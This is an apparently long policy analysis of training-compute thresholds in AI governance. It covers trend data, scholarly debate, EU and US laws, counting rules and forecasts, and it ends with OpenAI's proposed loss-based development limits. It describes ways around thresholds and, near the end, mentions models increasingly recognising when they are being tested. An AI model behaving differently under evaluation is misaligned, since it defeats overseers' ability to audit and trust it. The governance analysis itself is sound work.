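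In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly and that other developers often reproduced new models within a year or two. A regulator would therefore want to identify the models that deserved attention before anyone trained them. Test results come too late for that, but developers plan their use of compute in advance because it is so expensive. The paper gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, which was perhaps more than any model had used so far and is about five times the later estimate for GPT-4.

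So the threshold relied on trend data to locate the frontier in mid-2023 but made almost no use of the growth rate. Anderljung and colleagues offered it as an option, not a definite recommendation. Because better algorithms would make models below the threshold more capable, they suggested lowering it by formula, much as US law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. They also left open whether advanced AI would keep requiring large resources. They thought that if millions of people could build it, governments might do better to regulate its use and defend against misuse.

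Sastry and colleagues made the fullest use of the trend in February 2024. They report that compute for notable models had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. (One caption gives the doubling time before 2010 as 1.8 months, which is clearly a mistake for 1.8 years.) Over the same period, the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years, growing roughly 40- to 90-fold. By these figures, spending on training must have grown between 4-million-fold and 10-million-fold.

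The paper takes this spending as a sign that compute matters, since developers probably wouldn't pay so much for something that didn't improve their models. That inference is sensible, though the spending shows what developers believe about compute more than what compute does. The paper also cites scaling laws as direct evidence of compute's effect.

The rest of the paper's case is about the hardware. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Computing power that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

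These texts come from a fairly small group. Six people contributed to both the 2023 and the 2024 paper, and Heim thanks Markus Anderljung and Jaime Sevilla in his series. Agreement among the texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

### The argument in seven premises

None of the texts lays out the whole argument in order. Put together, it runs roughly as follows, with the basis of each premise in brackets:

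1. The most capable models, including the first to have a new dangerous ability, need very large amounts of compute. (Trend data and scaling laws)
2. Developers and regulators can measure that compute. (Trend data)
3. Only a few organisations use compute on the largest scale. (Trend data)
4. Authorities can detect computing on that scale. (Facts about chips)
5. Whoever controls the chips can keep particular people from using them. (Facts about chips)
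6. A handful of companies dominate the making of advanced chips. (Facts about chips)
7. Some harms from AI would be too severe to put right afterwards, so governments need to act early. (A judgement about risk)

The conclusion is that governments should use compute to follow AI development, to influence who builds what, and to enforce limits.

None of the argument's premises includes a doubling time, so the argument could stay the same after the correction from 3.4 months to about six. The growth rate does affect how urgent the matter is and how soon a fixed number goes out of date.

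Growth in compute alone can't establish the first premise, which needs evidence about performance. That evidence is strong for models that differ a thousandfold in compute and weak for models that used similar amounts. The trend studies support the second premise well, because outsiders were able to estimate the compute used in hundreds of training runs, at least while developers published the details. Sastry and colleagues point out that "quantifiable" can refer either to the capacity of a cluster of chips or to the number of operations that went into one model. The capacity of a cluster is easier to establish when a developer is secretive.

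The growth trend both supports and complicates Premise 3. Rising costs leave fewer organisations able to keep up with the largest runs, but growth in compute also means that more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Their median for 10^26 FLOP is 81. The largest users may well remain few, but a rule with a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover others too.

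### The case for public computing

The same data led several of these writers to a quite different conclusion, that governments should pay for computing power so that universities can take part. OpenAI suggested more funding for academic research in its 2019 addendum. Whittlestone and Clark argued in 2021 that if compute for some projects became ten to a hundred times as expensive, governments should make sure they could fund some researchers to work at that scale.

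Heim thought publicly funded AI groups would be unable to compete unless they became more like high-energy physics groups, which spend much of their money on equipment. When a reader questioned this, Heim replied that evidence that algorithms were the stronger driver of progress would be a reason to reconsider. That condition was fair, and later research on algorithmic efficiency raises the question of whether it has been met.

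By 2024 governments had begun to give researchers access to compute. Sastry and colleagues list the National AI Research Resource in the United States, a similar programme in Britain and the EU's EuroHPC. They worry that professors are leaving for companies with more compute, which could leave fewer people to train doctoral students and to check what companies say about their models. Governments could give researchers credits for commercial cloud services, which is quick but may strengthen the three companies that dominate that market. Building public computing facilities avoids this but requires new institutions.

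The argument for public computing needs only premises 1 and 3, so it would hold even if chips were easy to hide and AI posed no danger. It treats concentration as a problem because concentration makes universities' work harder, even though it makes regulators' work easier. The two policies can still coexist, because a research cluster well below the frontier would not be among the largest users.

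However, this trend limits what public money can achieve. The cost of the largest runs is growing 3.5x a year, so a budget that covers one such run today would cover about a twelfth of one in two years. Governments can buy useful research this way, but they would have to more than triple the budget every year to match the leading companies.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, was a listed contributor to the 2023 paper on frontier regulation, though according to the paper, being listed did not imply agreement with all of it. A year later, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

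Hooker mainly objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can get better performance from the same amount of training compute by selecting better data and fine-tuning models on instructions, and models can improve further by using more compute when they answer. Small models therefore often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

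These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare models by parameter count, while the thresholds are set in training operations. Llama 3 8B, for example, took more compute to train than the much larger Chinchilla. The objection is still sound, but estimates of algorithmic efficiency support it better than the leaderboard does. Even the low estimates imply that, within about five years, a model can reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute.

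A second objection, raised by Hooker, is that no policy had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rather than some other figure. Such an explanation would have been hard to give, because researchers were poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur in models far below either threshold. No deployed model had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time, so that threshold was purely a precaution against future models, and Hooker wanted governments to say which future risks they had in mind.

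The laws were also vague about how to count training compute. Once the total has legal consequences, developers have a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest figure, and for a distilled model the choice can change the figure more than fourfold.

Hooker recommends a threshold that moves each year to a fixed percentile of newly released models, and an index that combines several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes similar recommendations to policymakers. Cohere trains language models, so it has a stake in where thresholds are set. A practical weakness of the percentile approach is that if developers release many more small models, the 95th percentile falls even if the largest models use as much compute as before. Someone would also have to decide which models to include and find out how much compute each one used, which developers often don't publish.

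All this counts against premises 1 and 2, but not against the facts about chips. A government could therefore accept everything Hooker says about thresholds and still restrict chip exports or require companies to register large data centres. Those policies would become much less useful only if small amounts of compute became enough for the most dangerous models.

### The first-filter reply

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) concede that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk. In a simple chain with independent errors, the correlations multiply. If each were 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3 ≈ 0.51, and compute would explain about a quarter of the variation in risk. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody has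 measured the correlation between capability and risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, not measure their risk. Evaluations of those models then determine which safeguards they need. The cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Regulators already use thresholds this way in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full assessment only if it does. The EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

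Compute suits this first step because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Capability tests indicate risk better, but they are harder to run and require a model to test. A compute threshold also spares small developers, since 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume.

One argument is that the exact method of counting compute isn't critical because training compute grows about 4x a year. A 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, which is negligible when choosing where to set a threshold but matters more to a company whose model lands just above it.

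Heim and Koessler accuse Hooker of lacking nuance and misdescribing the laws, but both sides think compute is a poor measure of risk, and both want regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures. They disagree on whether compute is still good enough for sorting models.

I think the reply handles false alarms well and missed cases badly.

The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, but a dangerous model below it gets no evaluation, so no later stage can correct the mistake. The filter therefore still depends on a weaker form of premise 1, that dangerous models seldom fall far below the threshold.

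In 2024 it was reasonable to assume that the leading language models would be those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still current, said this had consistently been the case. GPT-5 very probably broke that pattern, and according to Anthropic, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of its 2026 models. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also mean many more models to process.

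Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute has held up particularly badly. They gave it because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Within months, however, developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, which a count of pre-training alone would exclude.

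### Responses in 2025 and 2026

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later supported using compute as a filter, saying it may be most useful as an initial metric for finding models that need further review. The paper also shows how quickly compute figures become outdated. Citing Heim and Koessler, it still described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier in March 2025, although Grok 3 had passed that level in February.

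*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a much more consequential use of compute, as a threshold for pausing AI development. It argues that evaluations cannot find failures nobody has thought to test for. This is a real weakness of evaluations, but it doesn't make compute any more accurate. By Heim and Koessler's rule, such a crude metric should not trigger such a drastic step. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms will weaken any threshold, and recommends that regulators be able to revise the numbers quickly.

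In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discussed Hooker's critique and described three ways around a training threshold. A developer can use more compute when the model answers, distil a larger model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute. All three weaken premise 1, but none makes a large data centre harder to find.

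*The Closing Window* (August 2026) recommends that governments require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware. It focuses particularly on systems that could automate AI research, and acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Hardware reporting relies on counting chips and knowing who has them, which remains possible even when training compute reveals little about what a particular model can do.

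## Compute thresholds in law and how trend data bear on them

Nearly every law that relies on training compute sets its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. President Joe Biden chose 10^26 in October 2023 for Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 for the AI Act that December. California and New York adopted 10^26 after the federal government dropped it.

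| Law or order | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report training runs, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
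| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 |

### The laws and their present status

The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One model seems to have passed that threshold early on, when no known model had reached 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes a separate rule for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster capable of exactly 10^20 operations per second would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

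President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a newer one, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which relies on capability instead of compute. Agencies use a classified process to test models' cyber capabilities and decide which models the order covers, and developers take part voluntarily. The research service also mentions a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, with rules on transparency and security testing for frontier models, but gives no compute figure for it.

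Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Its changes include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The threshold remains 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes these amendments.

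California's law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same compute threshold and a minimum compute cost of $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

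### Where the numbers came from

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP fits the largest models of 2023. The Commission said in its questions and answers on the Act that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series for the Commission's research centre, also think the negotiators probably wanted to capture the leading models.

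The 10^25 FLOP threshold is a round number a little below Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and Gemini Ultra (5 × 10^25 FLOP). The 90% interval for GPT-4 extends from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders couldn't be sure that GPT-4 exceeded a threshold meant to include it.

Biden's order contains no explanation for its 10^26 threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had used the number as an example in July 2023. It was well above the later estimate for GPT-4, so it was suited to flagging the next generation of models and put no immediate duties on developers of existing language models. The two laws therefore differ mainly in purpose. The EU wanted to cover the leading models already on the market, while the US government wanted to be told about their successors.

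SB 1047, an earlier California bill, combined a threshold of 10^26 with a cost test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that legislators first decide what a policy should achieve and then choose a threshold to match. It also called for a way to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53 became law three months after the report with the same 10^26 threshold, and its text gives no reason for choosing that figure.

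Only one threshold, a much lower one in the EU, has published calculations behind it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission based this threshold on eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different value in a public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its smaller examples were academic research models that the Act should not cover. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

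### What developers have to count

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The rule extends well beyond pre-training compute, the only kind Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count in 2024.

| Counts toward the 10^25 line | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
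| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| Any other compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Training reward models, failed experiments, and recalculation to save memory |

A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. By the same logic, it should also count attempts it discards during reinforcement learning. For a distilled model such as Gemma 3 12B, the total under the rules is probably 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the middle of its three possible totals, which includes the teacher's forward passes but not the teacher's training.

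The Commission does not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer slightly above the 10^25 FLOP threshold could therefore publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute that produced them, even though the model would be the same.

California's statute counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could well calculate a higher total for the EU than for California.

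Developers in the EU may use either of the standard estimation methods, counting chip time or counting operations, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For ordinary language models, they can use the 6ND formula if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of its context length (the number of tokens it can read at once). Practically every language model passes this test. It looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, compared context length with the width of the network's layers, not the number of parameters. The error probably matters little for frontier models. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

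Outsiders cannot estimate training compute to anywhere near a 30% margin. Epoch AI's most reliable grade allows an error of 3x, so its figures could reveal a gross misstatement but not whether a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is actually above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported figures without an independent technical check. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring estimates by both methods, investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting whistleblowers. They also warn that the Commission may lack the legal authority to obtain usage data from cloud providers.

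The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be certain enough one to three weeks before that run begins, when there is no model to test yet. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep counting throughout the model's development, because later reinforcement learning could take the total over it.

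The rules are looser for other companies that modify a finished model. They take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could spend 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP modifying it without taking on those duties. If the company used that much compute to train a new model, it would have to notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as forward-looking.

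### When the largest runs cross a line

Trend data make it possible to estimate how long a threshold will stay ahead of the largest models. If the largest run takes C operations and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a threshold T after

years = ln(T / C) / ln g

Suppose someone had made this calculation for 10^26 FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. At 5x growth a year, the largest run would have crossed the threshold after one year, in March 2024. At 4x, it would have taken 14 months, until May 2024. The first model known to cross it was Grok 3 in February 2025, nine to eleven months later than projected.

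The assumed growth rates were about right. Grok 3 took about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 23 months earlier, which is growth of 4.4x a year, between the two assumed rates. But the date was harder to predict because records come in jumps. After Gemini Ultra in December 2023, no known model set a new record until Grok 3, which used 3.5 times the threshold. The starting point is also uncertain. If the estimate for GPT-4 is wrong by a factor of three, the predicted date moves by about eight months at 5x a year. A legislature can use the trend to tell roughly which year frontier models will pass a threshold, but should not rely on it to predict the month.

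Even that rough answer would have been useful, because laws take years to apply:

| Date | Largest known run | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, Biden signs the US order | GPT-4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| August 2024, the EU AI Act enters into force | Gemini Ultra | 5 | 0.5 |
| August 2025, EU duties begin | Grok 4 | 50 | 5 |
| January 2026, California's law takes effect | Grok 4 | 50 | 5 |

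The EU's compute threshold was just below the compute used in the largest training runs when negotiators agreed on it. By the time developers first had to comply, the largest runs used 50 times the threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered only future models in 2023, but xAI and OpenAI had already exceeded it by the time the state began enforcing it.

### How many models are above each line

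For a regulator, the number of models to assess matters more than the date when the first model crosses a threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time. It then estimates how many of the notable models expected that year will exceed a given threshold, assuming that their compute is distributed relative to the largest run as it was in past years.

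In the median scenario, ten models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 count is 61 in a cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, and 528 in an aggressive one. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP delays the first models by about a year, but over 100 would still exceed it by 2030.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI expects about that many by the end of 2027. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their intervals extend from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range to help much in deciding how many staff to hire.

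The counts so far are at or below the low end of the forecasts. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Among models it listed up to September 2025, only three were known to exceed 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Seven more would have had to appear within a few months to reach the projected ten by January. Other models may have passed 10^26 without a public estimate of their compute. But Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the forecasts may also have overestimated how much compute a competitive model needs.

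Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that 165 models will be above 10^25 by the end of 2028, up from 33 in mid-2025. That would mean 38 new models a year, compared with about 15 a year since GPT-4. This is a large increase, but a well-staffed office could perhaps manage it.

The number of models above a threshold depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts each new pre-training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are a single model. The European Commission also treats everything a developer does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model, so the two counts should be broadly comparable. A regulator that counted every release separately would find many more. Epoch AI's projection also covers only notable models, and it warns that the true number could be four times higher for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below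 the frontier, as 10^25 FLOP soon will be on present trends.

### Too many models caught, and capable ones missed

As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold can end up covering models that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

The corrections for these failures conflict. A threshold has to rise by a factor of about 5 each year to keep pace with the largest runs, but it has to fall by a factor of about 3 each year to stay at the same level of capability, if that estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10^26 under the first rule and 1.1 × 10^24 under the second. That is a 225-fold gap, and it grows 15-fold each year.

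Lawmakers have to decide whether a compute threshold should track the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger. The EU's legal definition points toward the first. It describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission does not take this to mean a fixed level. On that reading, a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 can drop out of the category when better ones appear, even if it is just as dangerous as before. Someone mainly worried about models helping people build biological weapons would want a fixed level, since a model doesn't become less useful to an attacker when a stronger one exists.

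Erben and colleagues also focused on the frontier, suggesting that compute be used to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They treated lowering the threshold as a last resort because it would bring in many old models. They considered two developments that could defeat this approach. Developers might keep improving the same base models through post-training that uses little compute, or algorithmic efficiency might rise faster than compute. They wrote that the first would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely", but they saw no sign of it and pointed to the continued growth in training compute.

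That judgement now looks too confident, because growth in the largest training runs does not establish that the best models are the largest. The study appeared in October 2025. Two months earlier, GPT-5 had outperformed GPT-4.5, although it was very probably trained with less compute.

### Ways to keep a threshold current

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 for the EU because 10^25 catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their advice is influential in this field, although it comes from a familiar group of researchers that includes Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla. Raising the threshold tenfold would delay the problem by about 17 months if the largest training runs grow 5x a year. It would also exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models from the automatic presumption, including some that were at the frontier.

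There is also commercial pressure to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. That doesn't make a higher threshold wrong, but easing the burden on firms is a different goal from identifying the most dangerous models.

A threshold could instead move with the largest known training run, for example by staying at a tenth of its compute. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest run, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly stable.

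If the threshold were a tenth of the largest known training run, one company's disclosure could change it for everyone. If a developer announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26, and even Grok 4, the largest known run until then, would only just reach it. Erben and colleagues warn that such a rule makes planning difficult and gives companies a reason to time their announcements. A threshold tied to the fitted trend would be steadier. If the law set the growth rate at 5x a year and the true rate was 4x, the threshold would be about twice as high as intended after three years, an error that a periodic review could fix. Neither version would cover efficient models trained with far less compute than the largest run, and Hooker's proposed moving percentile has the same weakness.

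The third option is to let an agency change the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to do this by delegated act, a faster procedure than passing a new law, when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing can be a reason to raise it, because it brings more models above the existing one. California's technology department has to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to make them.

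The EU's experience suggests that the power to update a threshold does not ensure that it gets updated. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on a revision that September. In February 2026, an internal list of priorities postponed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the work that would go ahead. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when enforcement began.

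Erben and colleagues propose reviewing thresholds twice a year. At current growth rates, the compute used in the largest training run roughly doubles between reviews, so each new threshold would have to allow for that growth. They also lean toward a permanent expert body that follows the evidence continuously. Such a body would respond faster, but developers would be less certain which rules will apply when a training run ends.

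Capability criteria can bring in models below the compute threshold and exempt models above it. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. This is the natural way to cover efficient models, so the delay in setting detailed criteria is more serious than the delay in changing the threshold.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission then considers, among other things, how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should have a reasonable case when the largest run is 40 times bigger. But the developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue until the Commission agrees. Safety measures don't count as an argument, because the Commission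 regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none.

This procedure makes an outdated threshold tolerable while there are a few dozen models to consider. If there were several hundred, the Commission would spend much of its time confirming that old or mediocre models are not at the frontier.

### Compute after training

None of these remedies covers inference, the computing a model does when people use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary approach and found no duties tied to inference in any of them. California's definition also covers only training and later modifications.

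Legal totals of training compute generally exclude inference, though the EU counts inference used during development to generate private training data. The EU also addresses another way around a threshold, reusing parts of existing models, by counting the compute that went into the old weights. But the legal total doesn't change when a developer lets a finished model write longer answers or make many attempts at the same problem. Ansari gives an illustrative example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers directly, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can try repeatedly. If those numbers were right for a dangerous skill, a model could have that skill with a tenth of the training compute set by the EU's threshold and a hundredth of that set by California's.

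## Other measures proposed beside training compute

A compute threshold covers only one training run at a time, which some proposals address by counting all the compute a company uses for AI research. It also measures an input to training rather than the resulting model's performance, which other proposals address by measuring pretraining loss.

### Research compute across a whole company

Developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, such as running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

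| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, the total comes from the share prospectuses. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from estimates of their training compute:

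cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million. Companies pay for the research some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

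The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's prospectus covers only computing bought from other companies, so the true total may be higher and the share lower. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

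All three figures are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, since chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. If a final run took 10% of the money but used its chips twice as efficiently as everything else, it would account for about 18% of the operations, which is still a minority. Better data is unlikely to reverse the finding for all three companies.

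A law could apply to companies with large research budgets, whatever the size of their individual training runs. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies rather than models. California's law partly does this with its revenue test, but that test matters only for developers that have already passed the compute threshold.

A company-level measure is attractive mainly because it covers firms that get excellent results from modest training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, yet it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, including compute for serving customers. The measure also exempts small developers. In the periods that Denain and Wu studied, any threshold between $300 million and $4 billion would have covered OpenAI but neither of the Chinese companies.

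A regulator enforcing a dollar threshold on spending for experiments could build on existing audits of company accounts. But the same chips can run experiments and answer customers' questions at different times of day, and a company close to the threshold would have a reason to record as much of its computing as possible as customer service. Chip counts limit how far it could understate the total, but they don't show how it divided its chips between the two uses. A fixed dollar threshold would also allow more computing over time. If a dollar buys 1.49x as much computing each year, the same budget pays for about seven times as much after five years.

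Companies that learn from others are harder to cover. A follower can skip many experiments if it knows which methods worked at the frontier, and it can train on a leading model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Much of the research behind such a model is then counted as another company's. One would expect followers to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax does but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

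### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed using loss to help decide when developers should slow down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls this loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

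Pachocki's argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A token that a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it more. He thinks that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training such a compressor on a huge amount of data, and that other methods mostly make use of what this training produces. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, loss should give some warning of them, even if AI systems take over much of the research.

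*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects models to become harder to audit, partly because they will more often recognise when someone is testing them. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Developers would then set the next limit.

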